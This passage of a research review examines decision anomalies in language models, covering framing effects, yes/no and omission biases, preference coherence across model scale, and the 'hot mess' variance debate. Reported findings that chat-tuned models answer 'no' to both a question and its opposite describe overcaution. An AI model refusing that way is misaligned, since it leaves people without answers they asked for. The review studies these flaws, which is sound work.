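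A framing effect that runs opposite to the human one violates invariance just as much. Suppose a model gambles when outcomes are described as lives saved, but takes the sure programme when the same outcomes are described as deaths. No assignment of utilities can rank the same programme both above and below its rival, and whoever words the question can decide the answer. A model that had simply copied people's choices would show their framing effect in the same direction, so the reversal is evidence against simple copying. Human text could still have influenced the model, because people tend to write cautiously about death, and a model could learn that caution without copying anyone's answer to a gamble.

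For some wording effects, we don't know which way people's choices shift, so we can't compare the models' shift with theirs. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (March 2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a voting problem. Everyone who votes A survives, and those who vote B survive only if about half or more of the voters choose B. The first version of the problem begins by stating that choosing A means survival. The second states that if most people choose A, the B voters will die, and if most choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while the three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

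The wording has a very large effect here, but responding to it isn't clearly irrational. Voting B is safe only if enough others do the same. A voter who assumes everyone has read the same text can treat the wording as evidence about how the others will vote, and a version that mentions everyone surviving probably attracts more B votes. Wang and Zhang had no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would respond as strongly.

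### Yes, no and moral choices

Moral questions provide a clearer case of an anomaly that people lack. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, varied the wording and added everyday conflicts from Reddit.

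The models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction over action, than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

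Omission bias needn't be incoherent, because an agent may care whether it caused a harm or merely allowed it. The models' other bias, a tendency to answer no, is harder to defend because it can lead a model to reject both options. For example, a model may answer no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. According to 404 Media, switching between such questions changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

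To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. So the biases did not come straight from human text, and not every kind of tuning creates them. The comparison covers only one family of models and cannot show which part of chatbot tuning was responsible.

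This result fits neither side of the debate well. On the inheritance argument, anomalies come mainly from pretraining, but the pretrained models lacked these biases. On the case for coherence, optimization pressure should remove inconsistency, but here that kind of pressure seems to have added some. One possible cause is that human raters see one answer at a time. A cautious "no" may look good in reply to either question, and a rater who never sees the pair has no reason to mark it down.

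The lean towards "no" could have several sources. In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes", its place on the page and the act of agreeing all go together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers from ten models of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The basic measure is

d = (share endorsing an action when "yes" endorses it) − (share endorsing it when "no" does).

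A model that ignores the answer word scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two scores is the pull of the word, and half their difference is the pull of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.49 with "no" first, which gives

word: (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

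position: (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21.

The model was biased mostly toward the word "no" and partly toward whichever answer came second. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model had almost no bias toward rejecting what the question proposed.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its yes-or-no score was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. Agreeing in a yes-or-no question always means saying "yes", so a pull towards agreement can hide a pull away from the word "yes" itself.

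These pulls matter most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes the chance of endorsing an action as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s)),

where θ is the model's position on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the bias, s is how gradually its answers change with its position, and the sign depends on the form of the question. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1 as an illustration. At θ = 0, the model endorses the action 88% of the time under one form and 12% under the other. At θ = 0.8 it endorses it more than 99% of the time under both. A test that uses only easy dilemmas would miss the bias. It is also a kind of bias that optimization pressure may be slow to remove, because picking the wrong side of a near tie costs an agent little by its own standards.

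Huang also let models answer in their own words and had other models classify the answers. The classified answers closely matched the positions the original models gave on rating scales. So these models seem to have fairly steady views on the dilemmas, which the yes-or-no format distorts. This is reassuring for researchers who want to know what a model favours, but much less so for people whose software accepts only a yes or a no.

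### Option order and labels

Even smaller changes can alter a model's choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted moral judgements, and they argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views therefore don't hold up. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with survey questions, but reports that several older models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing the labels A and B with yes and no raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%.

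The order of the options also matters. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and another that prevented more harm in total. Jev chose the second programme in 99.6% of runs when it was listed last and 65.6% when it was listed first. Order affects people's survey answers too, but in Ge and colleagues' experiment the human participants were much less sensitive to it than the conversational models.

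Limited memory, evolved heuristics and emotion do not obviously explain why a letter in brackets would change a moral judgement. These anomalies come mostly from the networks and their training, so the reply that anomalies result from human limits does not cover them. Developers can work around some of them by asking a question in both orders and averaging the answers. This makes the combined system consistent on that point, even though the model is not. It works only for variations that someone has thought to check.

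### Famous problems and imagined people

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognise it. Those texts give both the usual human answers and an explanation of what is wrong with them. Recognising the problem can therefore create a human-looking bias, if the model repeats the answers, or hide a bias, if it applies the explanation.

Imperatrice and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. Jev answered the original version of a problem like Linda's correctly in all 500 runs. On an edited version with the same logic, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Because 500 runs of one prompt test only one problem, the researchers wrote 30 more versions. Jev was wrong in 54% of its answers to these, always answering eleven versions correctly and nine incorrectly. Its success on the original version evidently did not reliably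 predict success on the others. Editing had the opposite effect in the framing test, where Jev's probabilities shifted in the human direction on the famous disease problem but not on the edited one.

Recognising a familiar problem may have created a bias in Chandramouli and Gernand's study. After reading cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak in which 400 people would die. There, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. Without the outbreak topic, the framing gap in both models fell to three points or less. The models may have recognised the textbook problem and followed its usual answer. But this was also the only scenario that mentioned deaths, which fits an emotional explanation. In addition, the matching gain version specified that 200 people would be saved but not what would happen to the other 400, so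 a careful reader might not treat the two versions as equivalent.

The other difficulty is that a model may answer as it predicts a person would. Wang and Zhang asked the model what it would choose if it were a living person, and Cheung and colleagues asked models either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them. When a model is asked for a person's choice, inconsistent answers may be imitation and reveal little about its own preferences. But Pilli and Nallur found with GPT-4.1 that a prompt without a role doesn't always remove the bias.

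A more informative experiment would use new stories, state all the consequences in both versions, and have the model make the choice itself as part of a larger task. The human pattern should fade if it depended on the model recognising a textbook problem, but remain if it came from curved values for gains and losses. Telling the model that a coin toss had picked the wording would test whether it was treating the wording as a hint.

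## Whether anomalies fade as systems grow more capable

If the human-limits reply is right, decision anomalies should become rarer as AI systems become more capable. Researchers have tested this by comparing large models with small ones, new models with old ones, and models that reason before answering with models that don't. Some report that consistency rises with capability and others report that it doesn't, but they often measured different things.

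Preferences are coherent, in the sense of expected utility theory, if some utility function fits them. Suppose a model faces Arbital's two Allais choices a hundred times, and every time takes the certain $1 million in the first and the 9% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function fits those preferences, but a measure of how much the model's errors vary between runs would not detect the problem, because its answers never change. A model with coherent preferences that occasionally misreads a number would score worse on that measure, because it makes errors in some runs and not others.

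Staying on task during long work is also a separate issue. Either of these models might be able to work on a program for a day without losing track of what the program is for.

### Ability and bias in people

Among people, greater intelligence does little to prevent many biases. Across seven studies in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), the psychologists Stanovich and West found that cognitive ability was essentially unrelated to framing effects, anchoring, omission bias and the attraction to certainty that violates expected utility theory.

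Ability did help with some other tasks, such as guessing repeatedly at an outcome with known odds. If a die has four red sides and two green ones, a person who always guesses red is right two thirds of the time. Many people instead guess red on about two thirds of the rolls, which makes them right only

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

of the time. Abler people were less likely to make this mistake.

Stanovich and West argue that ability helps only when a person notices that a quick answer needs correcting and knows how to correct it. In most of their framing tests, as in Bogdanov's study of working memory, each person saw only one version of the problem, so nothing prompted them to check their answer.

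This is evidence against the idea that human anomalies come simply from a lack of general ability. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the participants were mostly university students. Their abilities cover a fairly narrow range, which tends to hide correlations, while a few years of AI progress cover a much wider range.

### From older models to newer ones

An early result seemed to show anomalies appearing and then fading. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models…*, used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

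OpenAI's early models gave the tempting wrong answer more often as they grew, which the inheritance argument predicts. The chat models that followed mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning. Those models were trained in a new way, so size alone probably didn't cause the improvement. These questions also have a single right answer, which training can reward. But when a model sees only one of Allais's choices, nothing marks either answer as wrong.

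Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They varied the specifics of each scenario 25 times and presented every variation at five levels of background detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Across almost 2.9 million responses, the models gave the biased answer between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time.

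Larger models generally showed less bias, but it is hard to tell how much less. According to the paper's abstract, models with more than 32 billion weights can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, but according to its introduction, 39.5% is the largest reduction in bias. A larger model was also not always less biased. On a scale where 1 means no biased answers, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged 0.57 and its larger successor phi-4 averaged 0.74, but QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model with more than twice as many weights as phi-4, averaged 0.71.

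*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) notes that two reasoning models in this assessment, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on the other biases. This may be because arithmetic can settle some of the framing questions. In one example, a person must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A model that subtracts 11 from 100 can see that the first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time and choose correctly. The disease problem can't be settled this way because its two programmes have the same expected number of survivors.

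Another example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count choosing the certain 100 as a sign of bias. But a cautious agent could make that choice and still be coherent. Some of the improvement in larger models may therefore come from better arithmetic or a stronger preference for the highest average payoff, neither of which requires the model to have become more consistent.

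### Preferences and model size

The best-known evidence that models' preferences become more coherent with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 and seeing global poverty fall by 10%. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers to limit the effect of which outcome came first.

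They then tried to find utilities that would reproduce the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a distance from the middle of a bell curve into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1 for every pair. The model should pick the best outcome over the middle one 84% of the time, the middle one over the worst 84% of the time, and the best over the worst 98% of the time. If it usually picked the worst over the best, no set of utilities could fit all three results.

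In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its other choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across the models, predictability correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the taxi rider's. Random answers would form one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are circular.

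They also tested directly whether the models' valuations fit expected utility theory, under which a lottery with equal chances of $100 and nothing has a utility halfway between those of the two outcomes. Models with higher MMLU scores deviated less from this standard, with a correlation of −0.87 between score and deviation. The trend was weaker when models had to infer the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates.

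This is substantial evidence that anomalies fade, especially circular preferences, though it is weaker evidence about the others. The models differ in their developers, training data and tuning as well as their size, so a correlation across them can't establish which of these reduces the anomalies. The average gap on lotteries can also shrink while the remaining errors are still biased towards certain outcomes, as they are in Allais's problem. Combining the two orders also hides one anomaly, since a model that answers "A" whichever outcome comes first will look indifferent between them.

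Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's utilities changed when questions were presented differently. The utilities remained similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B, or changed "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" That last change reworded the request for a choice but didn't restate lives saved as deaths, so GPT-4o could pass the test and still show the framing gap of 41 percentage points that Chandramouli and Gernand later found in it.

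In one of their results, a human pattern even seems to grow stronger with scale. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount after one to 60 months. An agent that discounts exponentially reduces the value of money by the same fraction for every month of delay. People tend to discount hyperbolically, dividing the value by something like 1 + kn after n months, where k is a constant. As models became more capable, the hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better and the exponential curve fitted them worse.

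Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind just because time passes. With k = 0.1 per month, the agent values $1,500 in a year at 1,500/2.2, or about $682, so it prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by two years, it values the $1,000 at 1,000/3.4, or about $294, and the $1,500 at 1,500/4.6, or about $326, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. When the two years have passed, it will prefer the $1,000. Like the agent with the Allais switch, it could pay once to make a choice and again to undo it.

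The experiment didn't test for such a reversal, because the $1,000 was always available immediately. The researchers also left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. Still, the result is some evidence against the simple prediction that human patterns will disappear with capability. A model's choices can fit a smooth curve more closely because they have come to follow a human discount curve.

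### A harder test of preferences

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test for this. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved version of A to A, it should also prefer the improved version to B. If it chooses B instead, its preferences are circular.

The test used statements from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying a single desirable feature, to make a ladder of seven versions. After human checks and a review by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained. Models then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times for each pair. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, so a ladder passes against a given statement only if the rate never falls from one version to the next.

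When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better version about 97% of the time, so they could evidently identify it. But when they compared the steps with other statements, only 59.5% of the ladders passed on average. The table shows pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
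| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence by this measure doesn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model's values more coherent. Reasoning considerably raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

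The pass rates make the models look more erratic than they are, because one small dip is enough to fail. If each step had an 8% chance of a dip, independently of the others, then

0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61

of the ladders would pass, close to the average that the researchers found. GPT-4o's fitted utilities also mispredicted 8% of its choices in *Utility Engineering*. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a model can follow a utility function most of the time and still fail the ladder test often.

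A model can also pass easily if its preferences are lopsided. If it always prefers preventing an asteroid strike to any version of a kayak, the kayak's rate stays at zero on every step and never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and with reasoning, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable rise. With reasoning turned on, the GPT-5.4 models passed more ladders, but fewer ladders showed a reliable rise. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from more lopsided choices, which give an inconsistency fewer chances to appear. Opus also wrote the ladders, which might have helped it.

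A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the tuned version without reasoning. The real difference is probably much smaller, because the two versions were scored differently. Ties count as passes, and the tuned version's repeated answers can easily produce them, whereas the exact probabilities used to score the pretrained version almost never tie. The gap is therefore weak evidence that later training creates most of the coherence.

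The models failed more often on some subjects than on others. With reasoning, they passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. If so, the failures may be another case of Condorcet's paradox, like the three groups with different favourite cities, and greater capability alone would not remove them.

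GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are much newer than the models in *Utility Engineering*, but developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Repeating the ladder test on those stronger models would be more informative if it included only pairs where the model's choice changes somewhere on the ladder.

### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

If anomalies come from answering too quickly, reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan tested this with 30 written scenarios in which a manager must make a decision, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an added detail that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. Models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale.

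The score for each scenario is

s = k × (average with the addition − average without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. If an irrelevant number moves a model's average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, its score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. Kraishan also compared the sizes of the scores without their signs, since a shift in either direction means that the model responded to the addition.

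Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a version or close relative that answered directly, using 12,350 answers from seven models in four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores were larger by 0.031 on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157).

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to +0.074. The largest improvement from reasoning in that range is 0.010, which is small compared with a typical score of about 0.26, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a modest benefit from reasoning on these scenarios.

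These results provide little evidence about long reasoning, however, because the models used far fewer tokens than the highest limit Kraishan requested, which was 8,192. Claude averaged no more than 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117, roughly a short paragraph, at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and averaged between about 1,100 and 1,600. Reporting only the requested limits would have greatly overstated how much reasoning was tested.

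The average also combines biases that behaved very differently:

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human, statistically reliable |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite, statistically reliable |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
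| Availability | −0.035 | No reliable effect |

(Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, and availability is the tendency to judge events as likelier when examples come easily to mind.)

Anchoring is the clearest case of a human bias persisting. It appeared in every model and did not shrink with more reasoning. Asking a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the anchoring effect in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its size.

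The reversals are harder to interpret. All seven models answered the same scenarios under the same scoring rules, so a peculiarity in either could push every model in the same direction. Kraishan argues that chance in the selection of scenarios would not do this, but with five scenarios per bias, agreement between models is much weaker evidence than agreement across many new scenarios would be. Most of the framing studies of choices between gambles found that models without reasoning shift in the human direction, while Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly shift at all.

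Loss aversion creates a different problem, because the test may count a consistent policy as a large bias. Kraishan points out that an agent that maximized expected value would produce the observed reversal on these choices. This matters for the overall comparison because loss aversion contributes about a third of the average size of the scores. Reasoning could make a model better at maximizing expected value and so make it look more biased. In Claude and GPT-5.1, scores did move further from the human direction as reasoning increased.

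The anchoring results therefore count against the prediction that more thought removes the anomaly, at least over short stretches of reasoning. Whether the prediction holds for the combined score depends on what the loss-aversion scenarios measure.

### Errors that change from run to run

Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. When Hägele and colleagues tested it on language models, they measured how far a model's errors vary between attempts at the same task. They divide the average error into two parts:

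error = bias² + variance.

Bias here is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Variance divided by total error is called "error-incoherence", but "variance share" is a clearer name because the ratio is unrelated to whether preferences fit a utility function.

Take a coding task with one automatic test, and suppose that the model's program passes it with probability p. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1. Then

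bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = 1 − p.

The variance share is therefore p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, so on a single test like this, the better model always looks more incoherent. A model that passes nine times in ten has a variance share of 90%, compared with 10% for a model that passes one time in ten.

With several tests, the variance share depends on how failures are spread across them. Two models might each fail 10% of the time overall on ten tests. If one always fails the same test and always passes the other nine, its variance share is zero. If the other fails each test 10% of the time, its share is 90%. A developer could fix many of the second model's failures by running it again, but none of the first model's.

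Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. On all of these tasks, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected in an open-ended format.

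Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at that question's median length. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, although their accuracy was about the same. This is the paper's most convincing result. A higher variance share also doesn't follow automatically from models failing more on hard tasks, since a lower pass rate in the coding example would reduce it.

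Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. In the example where p = 0.9, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. If a system averaged nine independent attempts, the variance would fall to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. Averaging works for probability estimates, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

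The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, the variance share fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest group of questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the variance share rose. Total error still fell with size, both in these networks and in the Qwen3 models.

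*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper made too much of these mixed results. For example, in the Gemma 3 family the variance share fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. The critique also describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so calling it incoherent is misleading. In the discussion, a reader added that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a player using that strategy would have a high variance share however well it played.

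A co-author replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The co-author also acknowledged that the study didn't measure how many errors models make or whether the errors within a single run are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though it sometimes shortens this to "incoherent". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper's findings. He argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance would be less dangerous because, if it pursued a wrong goal, it would be unlikely to pursue the same one across runs or over time.

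Another response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, a rise in that share doesn't show which kind became more common.

The study therefore has little bearing on whether decision anomalies fade. Anomalies are systematic, so a rising variance share would mean, if anything, that systematic mistakes make up less of a model's total error. The measure also requires a correct answer, and the disease problem has none. A model could choose the sure programme in every run under one wording and the gamble in every run under the other, and the measure would not detect the change.

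### Long tasks

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is strong evidence that they can stay on task. If a job takes 500 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an agent that never corrects itself will finish less than 1% of the time. An agent that usually finishes must make far fewer serious mistakes or repair most of the ones it makes.

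Hägele and colleagues similarly say that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Their critic replies that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answers that the companies are reducing the total number of errors, which doesn't determine how much of the remaining error is variance. Both can be right, because a system may complete far more work each year while a growing share of its remaining failures is erratic.

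Success on long tasks is evidence against some inconsistent preferences. An agent that spent the morning moving a program to one database and the afternoon moving it back would behave much like the taxi rider and would miss its deadline. Training that rewards finished work should make such reversals rarer. The agent may also notice the wasted work and correct itself, as Omohundro expected.

A framing effect need not delay an agent's work. Suppose an agent must choose between a cautious way of storing customers' files and a riskier one. It picks the cautious design when a report lists how many files will survive a crash, and the riskier design when the report lists how many will be lost. Either program may pass every test and be ready on time. The agent sees only one version of the report and gets no error message showing that it would have chosen differently with the other. Its performance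 on day-long tasks could therefore keep improving while the framing effect stayed just as large.

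## Which parts of the reply are argued and which are assumed

Proponents of the human-limits reply argue for some of its premises at length and offer almost no support for others. The table covers only the support they offer, not later experiments by other people.

| Premise | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human anomalies have causes specific to humans | Brief: evolution corrected only what occurred | A bird and a car bumper | The same explanation covers framing, loss aversion and the rest |
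| 2. Violating the axioms can cost an agent something it values | Long and detailed | Worked examples and theorems | The agent can rank every pair of options |
| 3a. Systems will correct themselves | Long | An analogy with human self-improvement | The system can change itself and treats a loss as a reason to |
| 3b. Training and selection will correct them | An outline | A proof for forecasts, nothing comparable for choices | Inconsistency lowers the score |
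| 3c. Designers will build them to be coherent | Short | A missile defence system | Designers, rather than training data, determine how the system chooses |
| 4. The correction will go further than it has in people | Machines may have better access to their own workings | None | Corrections cost less than the losses they prevent |
| 5. People won't be able to predict what is left | An argument about computing costs | None | If people can foresee an error, the agent can cheaply fix it |

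### What makes people inconsistent

The reply depends heavily on premise 1 but gives very little support for it. Omohundro's bird example shows that evolution can leave an animal with a bad habit, but not that people's anomalies arose the same way. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro also gives a different explanation, that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. That explanation isn't specific to humans. If developers train a model to be both helpful and cautious, the wording of a question might determine which tendency it brings out.

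*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's thesis against people. People are intelligent, yet many show little interest in becoming more rational. To keep the thesis, Omohundro has to assume either that AI systems will have different motivations from a large part of humanity, or that people would develop the same drives if they became far more intelligent. According to the case study, this is potentially plausible, but his paper contains "no real evidence" for it.

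One reader of the critique supplied the missing kind of argument. People have short careers and discount the future heavily, so years of self-improvement are often not worth the effort. A machine without those constraints would benefit more from the same effort. This is a decent reason to expect machines to work harder at correcting themselves, which supports premise 4, but it doesn't explain the anomalies. A short career doesn't explain why a physician would respond differently to 90% survival than to 10% deaths, since converting one to the other takes about a second.

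### From self-improving systems to trained ones

Omohundro meant his argument to apply to any sufficiently powerful design, and he names neural networks among them. But the argument is about a system that examines its own structure and looks for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Gradient training, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, involves no such search. In its simplest form, each step changes a weight w by

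−η × (sum over all situations x of q(x) × ∂L(x)/∂w).

Here q(x) is situation x's share of the training, L(x) measures how badly the network does in x, ∂L(x)/∂w is how fast L(x) rises as the weight w rises, and η sets the step size. If a situation never comes up in training, its q(x) is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, so the network's behaviour there can change only as a side effect of corrections for other situations.

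Shiny bumpers had a q of zero for the bird's ancestors. By Omohundro's own distinction, a trained network therefore belongs with the evolved animals until it revises itself. A reasoning model can correct itself within a conversation, for example by noticing that two questions are the same and answering them consistently. But its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same tendencies.

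In reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of the training procedure, and the agent need not adopt it as its own utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites reinforcement learning's explicit objective, along with selection, as a reason to expect trained agents to behave like utility maximizers. It also says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, training on a consistent reward doesn't guarantee that the agent's choices will be consistent.

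The reply is strongest on the role of developers, which the comparison with the bird leaves out. Developers control q(x), so they can add missing situations and train on whatever goes wrong. Long tasks penalize every kind of waste, including kinds nobody thought to list. Capable models can also help look for flaws in other models, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it wrote the ladders for Ajayi and colleagues' test of preferences. If a model searched its successor for inconsistencies and wrote training data to remove them, it would be looking ahead much as Omohundro described, without changing its own weights.

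Corrections can also spread, because the same weights handle many situations. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, models trained in mathematical reasoning behaved more like agents that maximize expected payoff, even though their training presumably didn't reward consistency between gambles. Jev's failures on new versions of a Linda-type problem suggest that the spread has limits.

According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train for coherence directly, by training models to behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. The paper also predicts pressure toward coherence from systems with many agents, since each agent has to be predictable enough for the others to plan around it. But an agent can be predictable without being coherent in the sense of expected utility theory, for example if it gives the same inconsistent answers to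 Allais's problem every time.

This kind of training also requires someone to identify the irrelevant cue. Researchers have catalogued human anomalies for seventy years, so developers can easily include framing and anchoring, but they are less likely to think of a letter in brackets that changes a moral judgement. If consistency training is what removes anomalies, the human ones may well disappear before the ones peculiar to networks. The human-limits reply would then be partly right, but for a reason its proponents don't give.

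### From a loss to its removal

Even in situations that training covers, it removes an anomaly only if the anomaly lowers the score. Suppose that developers score an agent out of 100 on long jobs, and that its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent has a framing effect. Under one of two equally common wordings, it picks a design that costs it 0.2 points, so the effect costs 0.1 points on average. After 10,000 runs, the average score still has a standard error of

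10 / √10,000 = 0.1,

which is as large as the loss. Training on the score would have very little to work with. A researcher who gave the agent both wordings of the same job would see the reversal almost at once.

Training on human approval can reinforce inconsistent answers, which is worse than correcting them only weakly. If raters reward a cautious "no" to both a question and its opposite, as they may have done with the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, stronger training will make the model contradict itself more reliably.

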